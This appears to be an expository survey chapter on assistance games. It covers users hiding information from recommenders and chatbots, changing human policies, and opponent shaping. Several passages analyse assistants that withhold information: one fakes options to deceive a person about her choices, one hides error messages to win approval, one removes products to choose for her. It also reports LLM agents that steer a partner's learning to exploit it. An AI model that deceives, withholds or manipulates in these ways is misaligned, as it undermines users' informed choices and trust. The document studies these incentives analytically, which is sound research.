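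An agent that reasons only a few levels deep also can't include a deceiver who reasons more deeply among its hypotheses. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives such an agent a test of whether the other player's behaviour fits its expectations, and a defensive policy to use when the behaviour fails the test. The agent doesn't have to work out how the other player is deceiving it. It can, for example, leave a game that still offers it rewards, which reduces the benefit of deceiving it.

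The defence led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation in a zero-sum game and in a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. It would not catch the buyer who refuses 8, though, because her behaviour fits the seller's expectations perfectly. A deceiver who knows about the test can also stay just within its limits, although this leaves less room to exploit the victim.

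### What people hide from algorithms

Real users adapt to what they think an algorithm tracks. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. Half of the participants were also told that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and they rated 3.6 more songs on average than the rest.

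The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the algorithm could not have caused these differences. People behaved differently because they believed different things about the algorithm, which contradicts the assumption that a person's policy is independent of the assistant. Some may have taken the instructions as a hint about how to behave, but the group told about listening time gave three fewer ratings than people told nothing, even though their instructions did not mention ratings.

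Most of this is people signalling more to steer the recommendations, rather than hiding information. The evidence of hiding comes from a survey after the experiment. One respondent described avoiding giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked, so that similar ones would not fill their feed. Another described leaving videos playing in an empty room to stay unpredictable. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers and report that about 47% of people described strategic behaviour on their own platforms. That figure is rough, because the classification varied widely between runs and the survey question gave examples of such behaviour.

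*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of TikTok users in which nearly 60% said they deliberately shaped their feeds. Some hid entire interests from the app, including one user who was keenly interested in religion but wanted to pursue it somewhere less frivolous.

Their theoretical model also qualifies the claim that people have little reason to hide when the reward is shared. In the model, users and the platform want exactly the same thing, but the platform assumes that early viewing simply reflects what users like. Suppose a minority of users would enjoy nine in ten mainstream videos and nine in ten videos made for people like them. The majority also enjoys mainstream videos, so if a minority user watches them, the platform may mistake her for a majority user and show her videos she never enjoys. In one equilibrium, minority users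 avoid mainstream videos entirely while the platform is learning about them.

Users in this model hide part of their taste because the platform would misread it, and neither side is exploiting the other. An assistant that treats people's behaviour as fixed can therefore lead them to hide information, a response its own model leaves out. Haupt and colleagues prove that users do at least as well on average if the platform anticipates their strategy when it commits to a way of choosing videos.

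When a chatbot has memory, a remark made for one purpose can affect later conversations, so people have more to think about when deciding what to share. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save some details without being asked (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026). *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about this kind of memory with 18 people in China, mostly in their early twenties. Interviewees withheld bank card numbers, unpublished papers, political views and home addresses. Some removed identifying details before pasting in text, and one rejected the memory feature altogether. Others believed that the system forgot everything when a conversation ended, which could make them less guarded.

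Memory does not always make people more reserved. The users of AI companions interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) watched what they said, and some deleted conversations to control what the companion "knew", yet many confided more over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some used a survey the person had filled in, and the rest did neither. Patterns of disclosure varied with the type of personalisation, while how close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The participants were paid and discussed assigned topics, so they may have had less to fear than someone whose employer or insurer could see the conversation.

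*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) reports that users disclose more when an agent brings up facts it has remembered, though the users in the study were simulated. Even these simulated users were more likely to decline to discuss a topic when it was sensitive. A human model with a single "secretive" setting can't represent this, because the same person may talk freely about a break-up and never mention her salary.

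### When the assistant hides information

An assistant that shares the person's reward can also have reason to hide things from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games in which neither player sees the whole state of the world. An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person strictly more information.

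The shared reward often favours openness. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The person can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log of the installation, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns on logging, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and their average reward is 0.5. By contrast, an assistant trained to win approval can have an incentive to hide error messages.

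The situation changes when the assistant knows something the person can't observe. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can only remove items from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so whatever she picks will work. She doesn't need to know the assistant has edited the list.

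Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she doesn't know its rule, she learns less from a shortened list than from a full one, but if she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she also learns which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere in this second sense, where the person knows its whole policy. But someone who has just installed an assistant doesn't know its whole policy, and may mistake the short list for the full one.

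The simplest remedy is to let the assistant say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send messages freely, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions and lets the person take everything she sees at face value. They caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them. An assistant that explained every item it filtered out would soon become tiresome.

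An assistant may also hide information to learn what a person prefers. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about who made the processors. Both available computers use ordinary processors, so the assistant can't learn from her choice which type she prefers, which is what it most needs to know for later jobs. If she always picks the option she likes best, the assistant's best response is to make one computer look like a graphics machine and see which she picks.

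She could instead reveal the important preference through a code, such as picking the first computer if she likes graphics chips. Like the code with the bell, this requires an agreement that she and the assistant haven't made. If they can exchange messages, she can say what she prefers, and the deception is no longer needed.

This example shows how an assistant that models a person's policy as fixed can conclude that it should deceive her. In the model, she keeps choosing naively no matter what the assistant does. The assistant's calculation therefore leaves out the risk that a real user who discovered that some of her options were fake would stop taking any of them seriously, in which case the assistant would learn much less from her choices.

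Assumptions about human error matter just as much. In another example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chance. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better one to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the average reward depends on her reliability, $\beta$:

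| Reliability | Summary only | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 3.93 | 3.86 |

At $\beta = 1$ the summary is better, because it spares her the close decisions in which she often errs. At $\beta = 0.5$ she also makes a fair number of mistakes with the summary, and the manual helps her be careful when the stakes are high. A designer who overestimates her reliability by a factor of two would therefore build an assistant that withholds a useful manual.

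Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products with an assistant's help. Each product's value had two parts, one that the person could see and one that the assistant could sometimes see. The assistant could steer her away from a product by hiding the part she saw. When the assistant had private information about two products and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding products wasted more of what she knew. When the assistant had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the reward. An assistant that underestimates its user may therefore take away decisions she would have made well, and she can't easily show it that she would have.

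### Privacy as part of what the person wants

Some people withhold information from an assistant, or from whoever runs it, for privacy rather than advantage. The standard assistance game cannot represent this preference, because the reward $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$ depends on the state of the world, the actions and the goal, but not on the assistant's beliefs. A designer can represent it by including in the state what the assistant has stored and who can see it. The person's goal can then include keeping certain facts out of that record, and an assistant that correctly infers one of those facts may still fail her by writing it down.

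A model that treats every departure from the best action as a mistake misinterprets deliberate concealment. If a listener skips a song she loves because she doesn't want it in her profile, a Boltzmann-rational model treats the skip as an error. With enough other evidence that she loves the song, the assistant will discount the skip and recommend the song anyway, overriding her choice more thoroughly as its inference improves.

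People who want privacy may still want an assistant to remember some things. Seven of the people interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) welcomed an assistant that remembered facts about their disability or body, because they no longer had to repeat them. But it bothered people when information turned up where they had not sent it. One interviewee, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had begun to treat the clients' organisations as the interviewee's employers.

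This suggests letting people control where information goes as well as whether the assistant keeps it. Several people Zhang and colleagues spoke to wanted to approve memories before the system saved them, keep different parts of their lives separate, and see and delete what it had inferred. Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic incognito mode that would let people watch something without affecting their later recommendations.

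Such limits can benefit the other side too. Suppose the seller in the pricing example promises not to use the buyer's first choice when it sets the second price. If the buyer is equally likely to be either type, the seller's best second price is 6, whatever she does first. A high type then buys at 8 and again at 6, gaining 6 in total instead of 4. The seller earns 10 on average instead of 6, and it also learns which buyers are high types, because they no longer have a reason to hide it.

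But she has to believe the promise. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed could delete memories on screen but still doubted that the company had removed them from its database. A buyer with the same doubt would keep refusing 8.

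## Human policies that change over time

The buyer who refuses a price of 8 is hiding a preference that stays the same. Preferences and habits also change, often for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A cook gets better at a recipe over several months, and she gets careless late in the evening. Her doctor tells her to cut down on salt, or a friend who doesn't eat meat moves in. An assistant that learned her habits before the change still has plenty of evidence, but only about how she used to cook.

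In the standard assistance game, a person can't acquire new goals because $\theta$ never changes. Assuming a fixed policy also rules out new habits. A policy with memory could still represent someone who learns from experience, but most human models depend only on the current state and the goal. In those models, anyone who adopts a new goal, forms a new habit or learns from experience changes their policy.

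### Five responses to change

Most research on this problem comes from work on agents that compete or cooperate with other programs. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts dozens of algorithms by how they deal with another agent whose behaviour is non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time. The survey calls the other agent the opponent, even when it is a teammate. Change is slow if the opponent's policy can move only a little between one round and the next, as when a person improves at a recipe with practice. It is abrupt if the policy can move by any amount, as when a person starts a new diet.

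| Response | What the algorithm does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | treats the other agent as fixed | keeps using outdated evidence |
| Forget | gives recent evidence more weight | may take a long time to learn |
| Respond to target opponents | prepares for a known set of behaviours | adapts poorly to anything outside the set |
| Learn opponent models | builds a new model after each change | needs the other agent to stay the same for a while |
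| Theory of mind | works out how the other agent reasons about it | takes a lot of computation |

The rows run from the simplest assumptions to the most elaborate, and later rows are not necessarily better. I-POMDPs, level-k models and cognitive hierarchies are all in the last row, but Hernandez-Leal and colleagues list all three as designed for opponents that do not adapt. Modelling what a person thinks about the assistant is a separate problem from modelling how she changes.

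The survey's running example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the opponent defects at random 75% of the time, so the best reply is always to defect. Then it switches to tit-for-tat, against which steady cooperation would score higher in a long game. A player that ignores the possibility of change keeps defecting. Forgetting old evidence doesn't help either, because tit-for-tat answers every defection with a defection, so the opponent still appears to be one that defects. To discover the switch, the player has to cooperate occasionally. One algorithm in the survey, R-max#, does this by retrying options it has not tried recently. An assistant that plays only jazz to a listener who used to love it has the same difficulty, since it may never find out what else she has started to like.

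### How long an old belief lasts

Type-based Bayesian inference starts with a list of possible types of partner, each with its own policy, and updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule. Stefano Albrecht and colleagues developed the approach for agents that have to work with strangers. In its basic form, it assumes, like the drawn-once model, that the partner's type never changes. It can therefore cope badly when a partner switches policies, as a small example shows.

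Suppose an assistant offers a person two drafts of each email. One type of user picks the shorter draft 80% of the time, and the other type picks it 20% of the time. The assistant starts with even odds on which type she is, then sees her pick the shorter draft 20 times in a row. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 4, so after 20 choices they are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, to one. Then she starts a job in which clients expect detail, and she becomes the second type.

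Each longer draft she picks now divides the odds by 4, so 20 of them bring the odds back to even and a 21st makes the second type more likely. Since she still picks a shorter draft one time in five, the assistant needs an average of about 35 emails to reach that point.

An assistant can avoid this by allowing for the possibility that she has changed since the last email. If $m$ stands for a type and $K(m' \mid m)$ for the probability of moving from type $m$ to type $m'$ between steps, the update becomes

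$$b'(m') \propto \pi_{m'}(a^H \mid s) \sum_m K(m' \mid m)\, b(m).$$

The static model is the special case in which nobody ever changes type. With a 2% chance of switching at each step, the two assistants compare as follows:

| Longer drafts in a row since the switch | Static belief in the second type | Belief with 2% switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | almost 0 | 10% |
| 2 | almost 0 | 34% |
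| 3 | almost 0 | 68% |
| 4 | almost 0 | 89% |
| 21 | 80% | 99.3% |

Three contrary choices are enough to convince the second assistant that the user has switched, because it never becomes more than 99.3% sure of either type. But a user who hasn't changed will also pick three longer drafts in a row about once every 155 emails, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that she has switched. When she next picks a short draft, its belief in the second type falls back to 34%, so the mistake is brief in this example. The mistake would matter more if the assistant had already done something it could not undo.

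A constant 2% chance of switching at each step also implies phases that last 50 steps on average but are often much shorter. This describes tiredness poorly, since it may start at ten o'clock and last until bedtime. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe models that give each phase its own distribution of lengths, though the designer still has to list the possible phases in advance.

### Partners who switch in the middle of a game

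*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests this difference in a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Its program, TALENTS, groups the behaviour of many simulated players into types and learns a response to each type. During a game, it predicts the partner's next action under every type and shifts weight towards the types that predicted well. It then takes a share $\alpha$ of the total weight and spreads it equally over all types, a method known as fixed share. With two types, a learning rate of 1 and $\alpha = 0.04$, this is the same as the 2% update in the email example.

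Halfway through some games, the researchers replaced the partner with one that played differently. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step continued to infer the first partner's type, and its reward fell in the second half. This fits the arithmetic above. A static belief takes roughly as much contrary evidence to reverse as it had supporting evidence, so a swap at the midpoint can leave it wrong for most of the remaining game.

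Li and colleagues also recruited 119 people online to play four-minute games with TALENTS and two other agents. Teams with TALENTS scored highest. This is good evidence for the whole program but little evidence about how it handles partners who switch strategy, because the study did not include a version without the sharing step and nobody asked the participants to change strategy. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper on the same program, acknowledges that TALENTS can generalise only to people who behave somewhat like the simulated players. The mathematical guarantee for fixed share covers how well the program predicts its partner, which need not match how well the team does.

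An assistant can also adapt by keeping only recent history. One that counted just the last ten emails would reverse its estimate after six contrary choices. Shortening the window removes outdated behaviour but makes estimates noisier. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off in *CooT* with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It reads the last few games with a partner and predicts the best reply without retraining. More history helped up to five games and hurt after that, which they attribute to old games becoming a poor guide to the partner's current behaviour.

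Another test switched CooT between three simulated partners: one that dislikes standing still, one that likes it, and one that avoids picking up dishes. After a switch, CooT needed between one and six games, 3.67 on average, to do as well with the new partner as it would have done without the switch. This is fast for a program that isn't told its partner has changed, but six games is a long time for a person to put up with its old habits. The test used one kitchen, and every partner had a fixed policy before and after the switch.

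Other transformers have not learned to adapt this way. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested two standard methods meant to let a model improve from the history it is given. Neither improved over successive games, even when the models were given their teammates' exact actions. CooT builds on one of those methods but trains the model specifically to respond to different partners, which probably explains why it adapts. A model that cannot use its history to identify its partner has little chance of detecting that the partner has changed.

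### Detecting a change and reusing old policies

The email assistant with 2% switching suspects a change at every step. Change-point detection instead relies on one model until there is enough evidence to reject it. A simple test for the email example keeps a score that starts at 0. Each longer draft adds 1 and each shorter draft subtracts 1, but the score can't go below 0, so a long run of expected behaviour doesn't delay the alarm. The designer picks the score at which the assistant decides that the user has changed:

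| Alarm at a score of | Average delay after a real switch | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 emails | 135 emails |
| 5 | 7.8 emails | 2,265 emails |

Waiting about three emails longer makes false alarms 17 times rarer. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Some false alarms are acceptable in a writing assistant, but an assistant that rearranges a person's medication schedule should probably ask before acting on any alarm.

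To use this test, we must know in advance what the new behaviour will look like. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe methods that don't require this. One, MDP-CL, first explores and builds a model of the opponent, then keeps building a second model from newer data. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it discards both and starts again. Another, DriftER, monitors its own prediction errors for a rise. Both methods assume that the opponent stays the same for long enough to be modelled, so they suit a person who starts a new diet better than one whose skill improves every week. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same family of methods to cooperative teams.

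Starting again is wasteful if the person has gone back to an old habit, such as the way she cooks every winter. Bayesian policy reuse keeps a library of policies and a table of how well each one tends to do with each type of partner. If the assistant uses policy $\pi^A$ and receives a signal $u$ about how it went, then

$$b'(m) \propto b(m)\, P(u \mid m, \pi^A).$$

Suppose the email assistant now writes only one draft, and the signal is whether the user sends it unedited:

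| | User who wants brevity | User who wants detail |
|---|---|---|
| Short draft sent unedited | 90% | 40% |
| Long draft sent unedited | 30% | 80% |

The assistant is 90% sure that she wants brevity, so it writes a short draft, which she edits. She is six times as likely to edit a short draft if she wants detail, so the assistant's confidence that she wants brevity falls to 60%. After a second edit, it falls to 20%. The assistant now switches to long drafts, because it estimates a 70% chance that she will send a long draft unedited, compared with 50% for a short one.

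The method works without a full model of what the user does, but it needs the table in advance. It also needs a signal that reflects what she wants, which is harder to find in an assistance game because the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see. An extension called BPR+ starts with an empty library, treats a drop in performance as a sign that behaviour has changed, and stores what it learns in case the old behaviour returns.

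An assistant that detects a change in a person's behaviour must also respond well to it. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) studied robots that handle objects alongside a partner who may change behaviour. Collisions after a switch fell from 2.34 per episode without detection to between about 0.99 and 1.29 with it, depending on the method. The best unaided method detected 85.7% of switches within three steps. In longer episodes, every method detected more than 95%, and the methods differed mainly in how safely the robot moved afterwards.

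### Predicting how someone learns

None of these methods is designed to predict how a policy will change. They are a poor fit for a beginner, whose policy changes steadily in one direction instead of switching between a few settled habits. In *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) modelled the learning process itself.

The program LeMOL assumes that the opponent updates its policy once after each episode, and it tracks the changing policy by learning the rule behind those updates. One neural network summarizes everything that happened in an episode. A second network uses the summary to revise a running description of the opponent, as the opponent itself might revise its policy after the same experience. LeMOL then predicts the opponent's next action from this description and its observations so far in the current episode.

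In a game called Keep-Away, a defender tries to keep an attacker away from one of two landmarks without knowing which one is the goal. LeMOL predicted the attacker's actions more accurately than a version that did not track the attacker's learning. LeMOL also did about as well without access to the attacker's policy during training as a standard method did with access.

LeMOL trains on complete histories of learning, so a designer who wanted to use this approach with people would need records of many users from their first day until they had stopped improving. The model's predictions for new users would then assume that they learn the way the recorded ones did. This replaces the assumption of a fixed policy with that of a fixed learning rule, which is more plausible for a week of practice than for a change of job.

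### Helping someone who doesn't yet know what she likes

People also learn about their own preferences. In the standard assistance game, the person knows $\theta$ from the start, but someone who has just moved to a new city doesn't know which café she will like best. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how to help people who are still learning what they like.

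A multi-armed bandit is a choice among several options, called arms, that pay off at unknown rates. The player has to balance trying new arms against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards she has seen.
2. The assistant sees her suggestion but not her past rewards, and picks an arm, which may be a different one.
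3. The person sees which arm it picked and what reward came of it.

Helping someone who already knows what she likes is easy in this setting, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. The assistant can pick whatever she has suggested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long they play. The same assistant can fail with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she has a bad first coffee at a new café and goes back to the old one. Soon the old café is her most frequent suggestion, so the assistant sends her there every day, and neither of them finds out that the new one is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck like this forever. An assistant can fix the problem by occasionally trying every arm on her behalf, provided she reliably suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other.

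The most surprising result concerns a crude strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, in which the person repeats her last choice if it went well and otherwise switches at random. Suppose she enjoys 80% of her visits to one café and 40% of her visits to another. On her own, she goes to the better one 75% of the time and never improves on that, so she enjoys 70% of her visits overall.

With an assistant, this strategy is as good as any. After the assistant sends her to a café, she suggests it again if the visit went well and suggests the other one if it went badly, so the assistant learns every reward and can use the best known bandit algorithm. A more skilful learner's next choice combines many past visits, so it may reveal less about how the last one went, and she and the assistant can do worse together even though she would do better alone.

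Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner choosing among four arms for 50 rounds. They trained one assistant for each kind, and another that assumed the person already knew the best arm and only made random mistakes. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistant:

| How the person learns | Correct model | Assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
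| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, an assistant that assumed the person already knew what she liked was worse than no assistant. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with an assistant that modeled her correctly than she did alone. That loss comes from imperfect training, since an assistant that copied her suggestions would have lost nothing. With its own assistant, win-stay-lose-shift fell 3.5 points short of always picking the best arm, almost matching the best learner alone, which fell 3.2 points short.

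A wrong model of learning could also do harm. The assistant trained for the near-optimal learner made four of the five learners worse off, including the near-optimal learner. But the assistant trained for the learner in the table's first row also helped the next three, so a designer may not need to identify each person's strategy exactly. All five learners were simulated, and nobody knows how many people reveal their experiences as clearly as a win-stay-lose-shift learner does.

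In another version, the assistant moves first and either picks an arm or lets the person pick. The trained assistant first tried all the arms so that the person could find out what she liked, then watched her choose, and finally picked her favourite itself. An assistant trained for someone who already knew her preferences skipped the first stage. If an assistant models people as already knowing their fixed preferences, it has no reason to show them new things to help them learn what they like.

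### Preferences that vary from round to round

In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' online assistance game, the person can want something different in each of $T$ rounds, so there may be no single preference for the assistant to find. In each round, she sees her current preference $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. The preferences can follow any sequence, but it has to be fixed before the first round.

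They measure success by regret against a share of what the best pair of policies would have earned:

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \max_{\pi^H, \pi^A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\pi^H, \pi^A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\pi^H_t, \pi^A_t; \theta_t).$$

The first sum is what a pair of policies chosen with hindsight and kept for all rounds would have earned. The human's policy maps each preference to an action, and the assistant's maps each action to a response. The second sum is what the learning pair earned. The factor $1 - 1/e$ is the limit of about 63% from the first section.

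Regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. Average regret per round therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, regret grows only like $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

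In this method, the human changes her policy rarely, on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ times, while the assistant adapts quickly, using an algorithm such as fixed share for each action she might take. An assistant that has to follow $p$ different policies over $T$ rounds has a regret of about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$. With the code, the assistant doesn't have to discover each new policy by trial and error. In the section on self-reference, the cook and the assistant failed because they both kept switching bell codes at the same time.

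The guarantee assumes that the human also runs a particular learning algorithm. Real people do not, and the guarantee for the assistant's algorithm alone is much weaker. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, which in practice means asking for a rating or finding a good substitute.

The guarantee also fails if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose the cook can ring a bell once or twice to ask for one of three dishes. To make a dish more than half the times the cook wants it, the assistant must respond to one of the signals with that dish more than half the time. Each signal can meet this condition for only one dish, so the assistant gets at least one of the three right at most half the time. An adversary who knows how both players choose can make the cook want that dish in every round.

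In hindsight, though, one of the three dishes was wanted in at most a third of the rounds. A fixed code for the other two would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the players fall short of that code by at least 1/6 per round, however long they learn. They could do better if they secretly agreed before each round which dish to leave out, but they choose separately.

In this small case, the best code gets two thirds of the meals right. The weaker target is 63% of that, or 42%, so players who get half the meals right still meet it. With five dishes and four signals, the best code is right at least 80% of the time. This raises the weaker target to at least 50.4%, and players who are right half the time miss it by a fixed amount per round.

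Few people have preferences that work against them in this way, so the proof doesn't show that assistance fails whenever preferences respond to past events. But the guarantee only covers a cook who wants soup on cold days, not one who has grown tired of soup because the assistant keeps making it.

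## When the assistant's own behaviour changes the person

A cook who has grown tired of soup because her assistant keeps making it has changed in response to its help. Help can also affect how much she trusts the assistant, how much she leaves to it, and how well she cooks without it. Let $x_t$ stand for this internal state at step $t$, and let a rule $f$, which may involve chance, describe how it changes:

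$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a^A_t).$$

A policy with memory could represent such a person, but most human models have no memory and therefore hold $x$ constant.

### What a fixed model leaves out

An assistant that knows $f$ values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, including the state in which the action leaves the person:

$$Q(s, x, a^A) = R(s, x, a^A) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s', f(x, a^A))\right].$$

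A planner with a fixed human model uses $x$ where $f(x, a^A)$ should be. It therefore omits

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s', f(x, a^A)) - V(s', x)\right],$$

which is the value of the change in her. It also computes $V$ as if she would never change, so the error carries over to every later step.

Suppose that each week the assistant can either make dinner, which is worth 8, or coach the person while she makes it, which is worth 10 times her skill. Her skill starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.1 after each week she cooks, up to 1, and falls by 0.1 after each week she doesn't, down to 0.

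| Weeks | Total if the assistant always cooks | Total if she always cooks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | 35 |
| 8 | 64 | 65 |
| 10 | 80 | 85 |

With a fixed model, the assistant expects her dinners to be worth 5 forever, so it does all the cooking however far ahead it plans. Measuring her skill again doesn't help, because after four weeks it has fallen to 0.1, which makes cooking for her look even better.

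### Learning how a partner responds

An assistant can learn $f$ from experience without a designer specifying what $x$ contains. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, built a program called LILI for agents that meet the same partner repeatedly. The partner keeps one strategy during each meeting, then chooses its next strategy based on the previous one and what happened in that meeting. This is the equation above, with each step covering a whole meeting instead of a single action.

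In LILI, one neural network turns the record of the last meeting into a few numbers that represent the partner's next strategy. A second network uses those numbers to predict the next meeting, and its errors train the first. LILI then learns a policy that maximizes its total reward over many meetings, with no extra reward for influencing the partner.

In one simulation, LILI has to get close to a hidden target on a circle. The target moves clockwise if LILI ended the last meeting inside the circle and anticlockwise if it ended outside. A rival program modelled the target as moving, but not in response to its own actions, and ended up waiting at the centre. A version of LILI that optimised only for the current meeting followed the target accurately. The full version stopped short or overshot to keep the target near its own starting point, and it scored higher than both.

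Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a save. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard learning program. When LILI earned a bonus for saves on the left, it drew 41% of the shots to that side, while the version that ignored its influence on the striker faced shots spread evenly.

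The evidence that LILI can steer people is much weaker. Against one human expert, Xie and colleagues used only the version that does not try to influence its opponent, which blocked 29 of 40 shots. The influencing version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a human's shots were imprecise.

*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, a 2021 follow-up, adds a reward for keeping the partner's strategy stable. *RILI* (2022) points out that both programs assume the partner always adapts in the same way, and it includes tests with simulated partners whose way of adapting changes. LeMOL, from the previous section, has the same limitation.

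### Shaping another learner

Opponent shaping means steering how another agent learns, whether or not that agent is really an opponent. The field began with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, whose method goes by the acronym LOLA. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected rewards. A naive learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed and takes a small step that raises its own reward. A LOLA agent assumes that the other is about to take such a step, of size $\eta$, and chooses its own step, of size $\delta$, accordingly:

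$$\Delta w_1 = \delta\, \nabla_{w_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\, (\nabla_{w_2} V_1)^\top\, \nabla_{w_1} \nabla_{w_2} V_2.$$

The first term is the naive learner's step. The second combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the other's policy with how agent 1 can change the direction of the other's learning. If the two share a reward, this term pushes agent 1 towards policies that make the other's next learning step most useful to them both. If a person learns by small steps of this kind, an assistant with this term would favour situations in which she has something useful to learn.

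Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays each player −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54, so the naive learner did better than it would have with another naive learner, even though it was being steered.

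LOLA accounts for only one step of the other agent's learning and requires knowledge of how that agent learns. *COLA* (2022) criticises LOLA for a further flaw. When two LOLA agents interact, each assumes that the other is naive, and so expects to shape it without being shaped in return. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, SOS, which combines LOLA with a more stable method. A separate line of work, beginning with M-FOS, treats the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game, so the shaper can plan over many updates.

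*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used this approach with two copies of a small language model that played games of 20 rounds. One copy updated its policy after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so it earned more if the first copy had learned to play in a way that benefited the shaper. The shaper also saw a running tally of past outcomes, but a control experiment showed that this extra information alone was not enough to shape the other copy.

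In Garcia Segura and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two naive copies ended up defecting and earned 1 each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 and reduced its partner's earnings to 0.10. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if both take a risk, a shaper raised both players' earnings from 1.30 to 3.96. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers changed only the shaper's payoffs, so that it did best when both cooperated. Its naive partner then earned 2.86. The same method harmed or helped the other player depending on the shaper's payoffs.

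Recent methods cover larger problems than these two-option games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a rule by Duque and colleagues that handles continuous actions and more than two agents. The rule takes an action's usual score and adds the other agents' gains from that action, weighted by how much better than expected the shaper has done so far. The shaper therefore favours actions that help the others when it has done better than expected, and actions that hurt them when it has done worse.

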